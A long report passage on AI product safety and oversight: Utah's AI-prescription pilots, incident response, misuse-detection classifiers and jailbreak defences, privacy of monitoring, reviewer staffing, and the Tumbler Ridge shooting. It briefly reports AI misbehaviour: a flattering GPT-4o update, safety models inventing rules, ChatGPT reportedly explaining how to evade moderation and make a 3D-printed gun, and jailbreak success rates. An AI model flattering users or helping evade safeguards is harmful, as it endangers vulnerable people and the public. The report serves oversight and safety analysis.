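Utah has published firmer rules for a much smaller release. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne to adults. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and within about 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of how oversight loosens:

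| Patients | Who checks the prescriptions | Minimum duration |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each one before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None given |

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's pilot, in which one physician approves prescriptions for the first 100 patients and the checks are reduced to a weekly sample by the end. To loosen the checks, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) limits the pilot to twelve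 months and prohibits Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. The agreement would not allow a rule like Google's, which makes users responsible for auto browse's mistakes.

A test of 100 cases will usually miss a rare error. If the AI makes a certain mistake in one prescription out of 20, the physicians are almost sure to see it among 100 patients. If it makes the mistake in one out of 1,000, the chance of seeing it is under 10% with 100 patients and 39% with 500. Even if 500 cases show no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170.

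The 95% target is also looser than it sounds. Assuming Utah measures it over 100 prescriptions, an AI that physicians disagree with 7% of the time would still pass in about 29% of attempts. The kind of disagreement matters more than the percentage. Five overlooked pregnancies would be far more serious than five slightly different choices of cream, because pregnancy rules out some acne treatments. Listing such serious errors and allowing none would add more safety than raising the target to 97%.

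The first stage is still useful because physicians approve these prescriptions in advance, which gives patients some protection while the common errors are found. Utah relies on other measures against rare errors, such as starting with a fairly low-risk condition. The 10% sample adds little, because if the AI made two serious errors in a month, the sample would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. Physicians must also review every reported side effect, which will probably uncover more errors, as long as patients realise that the cream caused the rash.

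An older Utah pilot shows how slowly a staged release can go. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* explains that physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In July, doctors were still checking every order, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. After about three months, the state had received two monthly reports and no notice of a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is reassuring about the AI and the doctors together, but it is much weaker evidence of what will happen when the doctors stop checking in advance.

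Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked for a suspension anyway, arguing that it was best placed to judge whether a refill meets the standard of care. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the AI office refused and said Doctronic's platform was "operating safely at the standard of care", partly because physicians were overseeing it. The Inquirer reports that the five people who oversee the programme are AI specialists and that none is a doctor. Whoever is right in this case, the question of who may stop a pilot should be settled before the first patient enrols.

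### When something goes wrong

A company needs the same clarity about its own products, because the person who notices a fault on a Sunday night can't wait for Monday's meeting. Severity levels tell staff how fast to act. For a consumer agent, three are probably enough:

| Level | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Agents are sending users' emails to strangers | The person on call switches off email access for everyone, then wakes the heads of safety, security and legal |
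| Serious | Agents order the wrong size at one large shop | The person on call blocks that shop; the product team investigates the same day |
| Minor | Receipts show the wrong return date for one shop | The product team corrects it within a week and tells the affected buyers |

Staff should set the severity level by the worst plausible result and the number of people exposed, not by the damage confirmed so far. OpenAI's flattering update might have looked minor on Friday evening, when the visible symptom was excessive praise, but it could have been critical for a user in a mental health crisis.

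Launching a feature needs approval from a senior person, but pausing one shouldn't. An unnecessary pause loses some sales and annoys users for an hour, while a late one can do much more harm. If an agent that handles two million tasks a day starts failing once in 1,000, a withdrawal that takes 24 hours allows about 2,000 more failures, and one that takes 15 minutes allows about 21. The person who approved the launch should decide whether to turn the feature back on.

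The switch should have several settings so that, depending on the fault, the company can block a website, disable payments, pause the agent in one country or restore the previous model. In April 2025, OpenAI had two options, and it quickly changed the system prompt while it prepared the slower rollback. In rehearsals, staff should switch the agent off during test tasks, time how long it takes to stop, and check that users receive a list of what it left unfinished.

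Engineers should save the evidence before they repair anything. Restoring an old model may overwrite the settings that caused the fault, and routine deletion may remove the affected conversations within weeks. The on-call person needs a single command that suspends deletion for the affected accounts and records the model version, system prompt, filter settings and times. Some of this evidence will be private, so SAGE encrypts the raw evidence, limits how long the company keeps it and divides access among staff.

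Affected users then need a message that tells them what to do, for example, "Our agent may have sent emails from your account on Sunday. Here is the list." The law may set a deadline, but users benefit from hearing sooner, while they can still cancel an order or warn a colleague. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users that weekend had little way of knowing that ChatGPT was praising their ideas more because of an update. OpenAI's explanations after the rollback were frank, but they appeared on its blog, which most of ChatGPT's 500 million users don't read.

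Within a week or two, someone who didn't run the release should write a review. OpenAI's account of 2 May is a good model in that it has a timeline, describes the testers' doubts and admits that the decision was wrong. But it doesn't estimate how many people received harmful answers or set deadlines for the promised improvements. An internal review should do both, and give each improvement an owner. The team should also turn the incident into a test that every later version must pass. They can run the test on the faulty version first to confirm that it would have caught the problem.

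## Detecting misuse and harm in millions of conversations

Staff can withdraw a failing feature only after somebody notices the failure. A customer may report that a shopping agent ordered the wrong shoes, but someone who plans an attack with a chatbot's help won't report it, and the intended victim doesn't know about the conversation. The company has to find such cases by checking conversations itself.

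OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) lists the tools the company uses to detect misuse and harm: classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching, blocklists and "other monitoring systems". These examine what users write and how users behave, within and across conversations, and trained staff assess whatever the tools flag. OpenAI gave no error rates and didn't explain how the tools fit together. Its other publications suggest that checks needing few resources run on everything, and that more intensive checks run only on what the first ones flag. This arrangement would be familiar at most large services.

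### Matching known files

Hash matching finds illegal images that somebody has already identified. A program reduces each uploaded image to a short code, called a hash, and compares that code with a list of hashes from confirmed child sexual abuse images. The company doesn't need to hold the abuse images. Photo hashes such as Meta's PDQ stay nearly the same when someone resizes a picture, so small changes don't prevent a match.

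OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that its hashes come from its own child safety team and from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child protection technology. Small companies can get similar help. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to lists from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children and a matching service from the Internet Watch Foundation that needs little technical expertise to set up.

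A match is strong evidence, because two unrelated pictures rarely produce nearly identical hashes. But new pictures aren't on any list, and image generators make them all the time. To detect abuse in new pictures, a company needs a classifier that estimates whether an image shows it. OpenAI used Thorn's classifier for uploads and released one of its own in November 2026, free to vetted organisations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, and reviewers would see 420 harmless images, such as family photographs, instead of 900.

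At fal, an early user of the classifier, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, another early user, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. The two companies measured different outcomes and probably have different users, so neither figure is a reliable guide to what another company would see.

### Finding 500 plans among 500 million conversations

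Text has no equivalent of a hash list, since two people planning an attack will rarely use the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the company uses small, fast classifiers to pick out every conversation that might involve subjects such as biology or self-harm, then has a slower reasoning model examine those conversations.

To see why one classifier isn't enough, suppose that 500 of a product's 500 million daily conversations contain a credible plan of violence. A fast classifier catches 90% of these plans and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. A stronger model then reviews the flagged conversations, and keeps the flag on 95% of those with real plans and 1% of the harmless ones.

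- After the fast classifier: 500 × 90% = 450 real plans, and 499,999,500 × 0.1% ≈ 500,000 harmless conversations
- After the stronger model: 450 × 95% ≈ 428 real plans, and 500,000 × 1% = 5,000 harmless conversations
- Precision: 428 ÷ 5,428 ≈ 8%

The fast classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, but only about one in 1,100 of its flags is real. If each case takes five minutes to review, the stronger model reduces the number of reviewers needed from about 5,200 to 57, though 12 out of 13 cases they review will still contain nothing dangerous.

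Each tool gives a conversation a score, and the company picks the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Moving a threshold trades missed plans against harmless conversations, for example like this:

| Setting | Real plans that reach reviewers | Harmless conversations that reach reviewers | Precision | Real plans missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 428 | 5,000 | 8% | 72 |
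| Looser fast classifier (98% recall, 1% false positives) | 466 | 50,000 | 0.9% | 34 |
| Stricter fast classifier (70% recall, 0.01% false positives) | 333 | 500 | 40% | 167 |
| Looser stronger model (keeps 99% of real, 5% of harmless) | 446 | 25,000 | 1.8% | 54 |
| Stricter stronger model (keeps 80% of real, 0.1% of harmless) | 360 | 500 | 42% | 140 |

With the starting figures, reviewers read about 12 harmless conversations for each real plan they find. Loosening the fast classifier finds 38 more plans, but reviewers have to read 45,000 more harmless conversations. Each extra plan therefore takes about 100 hours of work and means reading nearly 1,200 people's private conversations. That may be worth it for a possible murder but clearly isn't for a rude message, so a company needs a different threshold for each kind of harm.

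The 1% figure for the stronger model is easy to get wrong because the harmless conversations that the fast classifier flags are unusual. They include thrillers, game scripts, song lyrics and people joking about their boss. A model that wrongly keeps 1% of ordinary conversations might keep 5% of these, which would give reviewers 25,000 harmless conversations a day instead of 5,000. Engineers therefore have to test the stronger model on conversations that the fast classifier has actually flagged.

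Nobody knows the true number of plans either. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the company's own count of referrals, a little over two a day. That count leaves out whatever OpenAI missed or judged less urgent. If the product in the example had 50 real plans a day instead of 500, the same tools would deliver 43 of them along with 5,000 harmless conversations, and precision would fall below 1%.

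### Learning from examples or reading the rule

Engineers train a traditional classifier on thousands of conversations that people have labelled as allowed or forbidden. The classifier never receives the written policy, so it learns whatever patterns distinguish the two groups. These patterns are usually close to the policy, but they may include accidental ones, such as treating every mention of a knife as a threat.

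A newer kind of model takes the policy as input each time it classifies content. OpenAI released two of these models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025, and anyone can download and modify them. A developer supplies a policy and a piece of content, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its judgements matched those of human experts.

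| | Classifier trained on examples | Model that reads a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast enough to check every message before the answer appears | Slower, because it reasons first |
| Cost | High to set up, very low per check | Low to set up, high per check |
| Consistency | Gives the same text the same score, without a reason | May reach different verdicts on the same text, with reasons that may be unreliable |
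| Changing a rule | New labels and retraining | Edit the policy and test it again |

When reviewers notice a new disguise, such as the blackmailers' "friendly reminder", policy staff can add it to a written policy in an afternoon. To teach it to a trained classifier, they first have to collect or write enough examples. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often begins with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks in real use.

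Cost is the main reason not to use a policy-reading model for everything. At an assumed one cent per check, reading all 500 million conversations would cost $5 million a day, while reading only the 500,000 that the fast classifier flags would cost $5,000. Even with such filtering, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some OpenAI launches. OpenAI sometimes lets an answer start while Safety Reasoner is still checking it, and interrupts the answer if necessary. This is a reasonable compromise when the answer is an essay, but an agent should wait for the result of the check before making a payment.

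The newer models aren't clearly more accurate. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model got 46.3% of cases right in an internal test, and Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. A case counted as right only if the model judged the text correctly under several policies at once, so these scores understate accuracy on each policy. With five policies and independent errors, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better on complex risks.

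The model's written reasoning helps staff find ambiguous sentences in a policy, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy. In one of its own tests, OpenAI graded each picture by running a reasoning model ten times and using the consensus. A company can't afford to do this for every conversation, but it could afford to do it before closing an account.

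### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic combines written rules with training examples. Its staff write a "constitution" that states what is allowed, such as help with chemistry homework, and what isn't, such as making a chemical weapon. A language model generates examples from those rules, and engineers train a classifier on them. They still have to retrain the classifier when a rule changes, but nobody has to label thousands of real conversations first.

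*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., January 2025) introduced the method, which guards against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. On a random sample of 5,000 conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. At 500 million conversations a day, the same increase would mean 1.9 million more refusals daily.

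A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a successor that adds roughly 1% to the computation required. It starts with a linear probe, a small formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. The researchers estimate that, for one open model, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computation than a small separate classifier. They train the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that a single alarming word doesn't trigger it.

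The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that reads the question and the answer together. The final score combines both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. In a one-month trial that scored live conversations without blocking any, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

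Anthropic calls this an 87% drop in refusals from the original 0.38%. The comparison in the paper is less flattering, because the researchers also rebuilt the older design and measured it again:

| Design | Computing cost compared with the older design | Refusals on live traffic | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for question and answer | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
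| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

Measured this way, refusals fell by about a third, and the design without a probe refused even fewer requests. The cost saving is more impressive than the security gain, which is likely but less certain. At the older design's rate, testers would be expected to find about four serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

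### Patterns across an account

Some harm is visible only over time. OpenAI notes that a message can seem harmless alone and worrying as part of a long conversation or several conversations. Weak signs can add up quickly. Suppose one account in a million belongs to someone planning an attack, and each of three signs is 50 times as common among such accounts as among others. The odds that an account with all three is dangerous are then:

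1/1,000,000 × 50 × 50 × 50 = 1/8

That is a probability of about 11%, compared with about 1 in 20,000 for an account with only one sign. The calculation assumes that harmless users show the three signs independently, and often they don't. A thriller writer may ask about rifles, a building's exits and police response times in one evening, so a system that treats the signs as independent would wrongly flag many novelists.

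Mild responses suit such uncertain evidence because they do less harm when the suspicion is wrong. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be more cautious about giving information people could misuse if a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. A novelist flagged by mistake might get a vaguer answer about rifles, but she could lose years of work if the company closed her account on the same evidence.

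### Analysing conversations in bulk

Classifiers find the kinds of misuse their makers anticipated. To discover new kinds, a safety team needs a general view of what people are doing, ideally without reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built for this. The system uses Claude to summarise conversations, then groups similar ones and describes each group. It is meant to remove names and other private details long before a person looks at the result, as Willison explained in a post on *Clio* (2024). An analyst might learn that a few thousand people asked for help with tax forms, but not who they were.

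Anthropic used Clio early on to find a network of automated accounts producing spam to influence search results. Each conversation looked acceptable on its own, and only their similarity revealed the network. Later the company used Clio for research, including its Economic Index, which tracks the work tasks people bring to Claude, and a 2025 study of people who turn to Claude for emotional support. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says that data is anonymised automatically when the company uses Clio for research or to study overall use.

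The privacy protection also limits what Clio can find. It leaves out very small groups because a description of three people's conversations might identify them, so one man planning an attack would not appear. Bulk analysis is more useful for deciding what classifiers should look for. If Clio showed 300 accounts asking for the same oddly worded "reminder", policy staff could write a rule about it, and the ordinary tools would then flag the accounts.

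### Does monitoring chill speech?

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a friend, and some who ask about suicide, an abusive husband or their own violent thoughts badly need an answer. Critics of monitoring argue that people will stop asking such questions if they know that software checks every message and that a stranger may read some of them.

Evidence on how monitoring affects chatbot users is scarce. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance, although reading them is legal. Penney studied government surveillance, and people may fear monitoring by a company less. ChatGPT's growth suggests that monitoring doesn't keep many people away, but it may still change what they write.

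Strangers also read conversations for reasons other than safety monitoring. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) describes outside workers who read anonymised conversations to evaluate OpenAI's models, and OpenAI acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible. Worried users are unlikely to care whether the reader works on safety or model evaluation. The law offers limited reassurance, since *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the legal rules for monitoring individual queries are underdeveloped compared with the technology.

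The companies reply that human reviewers read very little, and only under strict controls. OpenAI says its reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user information. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026) reports that Anthropic keeps conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. It says that only a small group of approved staff can read them, and that each review is recorded in a log those staff can't alter. Some business customers still dislike the 30-day retention period.

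In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for selected customers that is meant to detect misuse without humans reading conversations. An AI agent looks for patterns across conversations, such as someone spreading the steps of a cyberattack over several of them. OpenAI receives a signal about the suspected misuse without accessing or keeping the conversations. It may then ask the customer for more context, and the customer decides whether to share any data.

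In the worked example, reviewers read 5,000 harmless conversations out of 500 million, or one in 100,000. A person who has three conversations a week would have about a 1 in 640 chance of having one read in a year. The risk is much higher for novelists, nurses and victims of violence, who write about harm for good reasons. They are also the most likely to censor themselves.

The replies do more to ease the fear that strangers will read a conversation than the fear of what might follow. Someone worried about losing an account or being visited by the police won't be much reassured to learn that a machine did the reading. Private Safety Processing is also a poor fit for consumers as it stands, because a company can ask a business customer for context but can hardly ask a suspected attacker. Monitoring seems justified for a short list of grave harms that the company has told its users about.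 Each addition to the list makes more people wonder whether a question is safe to ask, so a company should need a strong reason, not just curiosity, to add one.

### Where detection is weakest

Average results can hide a failure in one language. Suppose a language accounts for 1% of conversations and five of the 500 real plans. If the fast classifier's recall in that language is 40% instead of 90%, its overall recall falls only from 90% to 89.5%. OpenAI's own tests give some reason for concern. Its larger policy-reading model, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 85.3% on exam questions in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. Classifying threats is a different task, so the gap in detection could be smaller or larger. To measure it, a company needs conversations in each language, labelled by people who speak that language well.

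Image classifiers can have a similar problem. OpenAI published results for its new abuse classifier by the apparent race of the child, and Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) examine them in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. The main signal flagged 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing a Black child, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups, so its miss rate for images of Black children was two and a half to four times as high. They credit OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect it to find the cause. Competing classifiers may be better or worse, but their makers haven't published comparable figures.

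For pictures that ChatGPT itself generates, OpenAI checks the request before it makes the picture and checks the picture before it shows it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how often each check caught pictures that broke the rules, in tests with deliberately difficult prompts:

| Mode | Caught by checking the request | Caught by checking the picture | Caught by at least one |
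|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.2% | 87.3% | 96.1% |
| Thinking | 47.8% | 76.9% | 87.5% |

If the two checks failed independently, they would together miss 2.9% of such pictures in standard mode. They missed 3.9%, so their failures overlap somewhat. Both checks did worse in thinking mode, where the model plans the picture and can search the web before making it. But the model also made far fewer forbidden pictures in that mode, and about 99% of all test results were acceptable in either mode. Reporting only the 99% would hide the weaker detection in thinking mode.

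Voice is harder than text to check in real time. A text classifier needs a transcript, which loses the tone that separates a joke from a threat and contains more mistakes for some accents. The user also hears the answer as the model speaks it, so if a classifier flags the answer late, the system can only cut it off partway through.

Long conversations can cause both false alarms and missed harm. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 200-message conversations. Classifying the whole conversation at once avoids this buildup of errors, but it costs more, and a classifier can easily miss a warning sign from three hours earlier in so much text. Published tests may not cover very long conversations. For instance, when Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers, they cut conversations off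 at 20,000 tokens, roughly 15,000 words.

Agents leave even less text to check. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses for its customer-facing agents. It compares each request and reply with a description of the agent's job. In the team's tests, it wrongly approved 4.7% of what it should have blocked, against 25.0% for a general-purpose filter. But it doesn't check the actions the agent takes between the request and the reply. That may be acceptable for an agent that books rides, but a consumer agent could help a stalker by looking up a woman's gym timetable on Monday, ordering a tracking tag on Wednesday and booking a car to her street on Friday. Each action is ordinary, so a filter that checks them one at a time will approve all three.

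To catch this, the company has to check each new action against the agent's activity log, including entries from earlier tasks. A man planning a surprise for his wife could produce the same entries, so the agent could ask who the tag is for before ordering it. A stalker can lie, but his answer gives a reviewer something to compare with the rest of the account.

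## Reviewing flagged accounts, enforcing rules and alerting the police

A reviewer who opens the suspected stalker's case sees a gym timetable, a tracking tag, a car booking and his explanation that the tag is for his wife's suitcase. Nothing in the file proves he is lying. The reviewer has about ten minutes to decide, and thousands of other cases are waiting.

### From the flag to the appeal

In the process that OpenAI described in April 2026, reviewers first look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, act on a violation or escalate. Here the reviewer might find a chat from last month in which the man asked how close a restraining order lets him come, or she might find the couple's holiday plans.

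If the case looks serious, an investigator takes over. Investigators have more time and can see information a first reviewer usually can't, such as other accounts that use the same payment card. OpenAI's investigators rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A first reviewer shouldn't have to prove anything before escalating, because the investigator can send the case back.

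Whoever decides to act against an account should record the rule, the evidence and the reasons, since the person who hears an appeal will need them. The user then gets a notice that names the rule and explains how to appeal. Someone who took no part in the decision should hear the appeal. If the company has alerted the police, the notice may have to wait, because it could warn a dangerous user that officers are coming.

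| Response | When it fits | Evidence needed | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Fiction, jokes, research, victims seeking help | A plausible harmless explanation that the rest of the account doesn't contradict | A dangerous user carries on |
| Warning | A first, minor violation | One clear violation | Annoyance |
| Ended chat | The user keeps returning to hurting someone | The conversation itself | Someone in distress loses a conversation |
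| Temporary pause | An investigation is under way, or a thief may control the account | Reasonable suspicion, and a date for the decision | Days without the product |
| Ban | Serious or repeated violations | A clear violation that a second reviewer confirms | Years of lost work |
| Report to the authorities | Someone may be in danger, or the law requires a report | Specific signs of danger, or the illegal material | Police at an innocent person's door |

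Reviewers need evidence of a violation to ban a user, but they need evidence of danger to report someone to the police. A user who writes that his brother has just taken a shotgun and gone to find an ex-girlfriend has broken no rule, but his message may be the most urgent case of the day. A user who repeatedly gets around the model's safeguards to generate gory stories may deserve a ban without a police report.

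Ending a chat is a fairly new option. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will soon be able to do this when a user keeps fixating on hurting another person. This is a mild response, and the user can immediately open a new chat, so the system has to carry the warning over. With an agent, the company can also pause the agent's actions and leave the chat open. The suspected stalker could then keep chatting while an investigator checks the car booking.

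### How many reviewers this takes

The two-stage detection system in the earlier example sends reviewers 5,428 cases a day. If each case took five minutes, that would be enough work for 57 people. But reviewers also have to check the account's history, write down their reasons and take breaks after disturbing cases. A more realistic pace is 50 cases in an eight-hour shift, or nearly ten minutes per case.

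| Requirement | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| First review: 5,428 ÷ 50 | 109 on duty each day |
| Second opinion on one case in ten | 120 on duty |
| Round-the-clock cover in 20 smaller languages | 160 on duty |
| Days off, holidays and training: 160 × 365 ÷ 220 working days | 265 employed |

Languages with few cases are expensive to staff because they need night shifts too. A language with 1% of the cases produces about 54 a day, which is one reviewer's work, but covering 24 hours takes three people. The total of 265 people is more than four times the first estimate, and it doesn't include investigators, team leaders or anyone to hear appeals.

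The order in which staff review cases matters as much as the number of reviewers. If they read cases in order of arrival and fall a day behind, they won't see a threat flagged tonight until tomorrow. The system should put urgent cases first, and managers should track how long the oldest urgent case has waited, because the average wait can be short even when one threat has gone unread for too long.

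### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an education assistant and five pupils aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) calls it Canada's deadliest school shooting since 1989.

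Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account, in which she had described scenarios involving gun violence. Staff reviewed the account and considered referring it to the police. OpenAI banned it in June 2025 and did not tell anyone outside the company.

Accounts of that decision differ. According to The Next Web, which credits the Wall Street Journal with first reporting the dispute, about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations. Some saw signs of an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended contacting Canadian police, but company leaders decided against it. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province's lawsuit alleges chief executive Sam Altman was among those who overruled the staff. The lawsuit cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit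 Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* describes a complaint alleging that two recommendations were rejected.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026). Both accounts could be true if some reviewers thought the user was dangerous but leaders concluded that the chats contained no plan and that the rule required one. Outsiders can't judge this yet, because the full chat logs were not public as of early December.

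She kept using ChatGPT after the ban through a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the police released her name. In court, OpenAI has said that in autumn 2025 she complained about a new version of ChatGPT. That was months after the ban, so she presumably wrote the complaint on the second account.

O'Leary's letter followed a meeting with Canadian ministers two days earlier. She promised in the letter a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders, periodic checks of the detection thresholds and referrals to local helplines. She also said OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can judge the risk credible and imminent. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would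 have reported the account it banned in June.

O'Leary said OpenAI had worked with experts on the criteria "several months ago", so at least part of the change probably came before the shooting. If it did, nobody seems to have searched the accounts banned under the old criteria for cases that now qualified. Any company that lowers its threshold should run this search, which would take a small team a few days. Here it might have given the police a name before February, though nobody knows whether they could then have prevented the attack.

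Altman wrote in an open letter dated 23 April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI's commitments did not go far enough. The commitments were also voluntary, since Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report such threats.

### Is there a duty to warn?

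In March the mother of a 12-year-old girl who survived the Tumbler Ridge shooting with a severe brain injury sued OpenAI in a British Columbia court. More victims and relatives also sued, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports 37 claims in total. The province sued in San Francisco on 21 September, seeking damages and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it handles conversations that could lead to violence.

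OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss the cases. It filed the request weeks before an unredacted version of it became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It makes a similar argument about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and adds that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

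The therapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision. A therapist who concludes, or should conclude, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable steps to protect the potential victim. OpenAI can fairly reply that a therapist meets patients and is trained to assess them, while a chatbot company has mostly text from strangers. That reply is weaker here because trained reviewers had read the user's conversations and discussed calling the police. But if the duty began only when a person read the account, companies would have a reason to let people read fewer accounts. A law that required companies to have a reasonable review process, and penalised those without one, would avoid that incentive.

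OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, and that the plaintiffs quote her chats selectively, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). According to IT之家, Mother Jones has reported that ChatGPT also told her how to avoid OpenAI's moderation and how to make a 3D-printed gun. The refusals support OpenAI's defence of ChatGPT, but they make it harder to argue that there was little to notice. Few users can have met 1,800 refusals, so a simple count of refusals per account would probably have put hers near the top of a reviewer's list.

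### Missed attacks and innocent people

OpenAI gave little detail about its 200 or more police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that the company didn't say which countries received them, how many led to arrests or how the total compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI linked to two news stories to support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots. It has promised regular safety reports from early 2027.

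In one case, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil wrote to ChatGPT for nearly two months about what the police describe as plans to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. State police arrested him on 19 June, three days after they received the case, because they believed he meant to act before the 20th. OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began, so it can't be one of the 200.

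At the farm, the police found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police station, said the search corroborated everything the platform had provided (BBC News Mundo, *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera*, 2026). The man denies meaning to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He was released after 54 days in custody, with an electronic tag and a ban on contacting the boy. Prosecutors had not charged him by mid-September. In Brazil, planning a crime is usually not an offence until the person starts to carry it out.

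Other referrals have ended differently. A 25-year-old in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and described the places she often went. OpenAI reported him, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In April, after an alert from the FBI, a French police tactical unit arrested a man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Officers found no weapon, prosecutors dropped the case, and the man, who had a history of psychiatric problems, was hospitalized against his will, according to Particle News.

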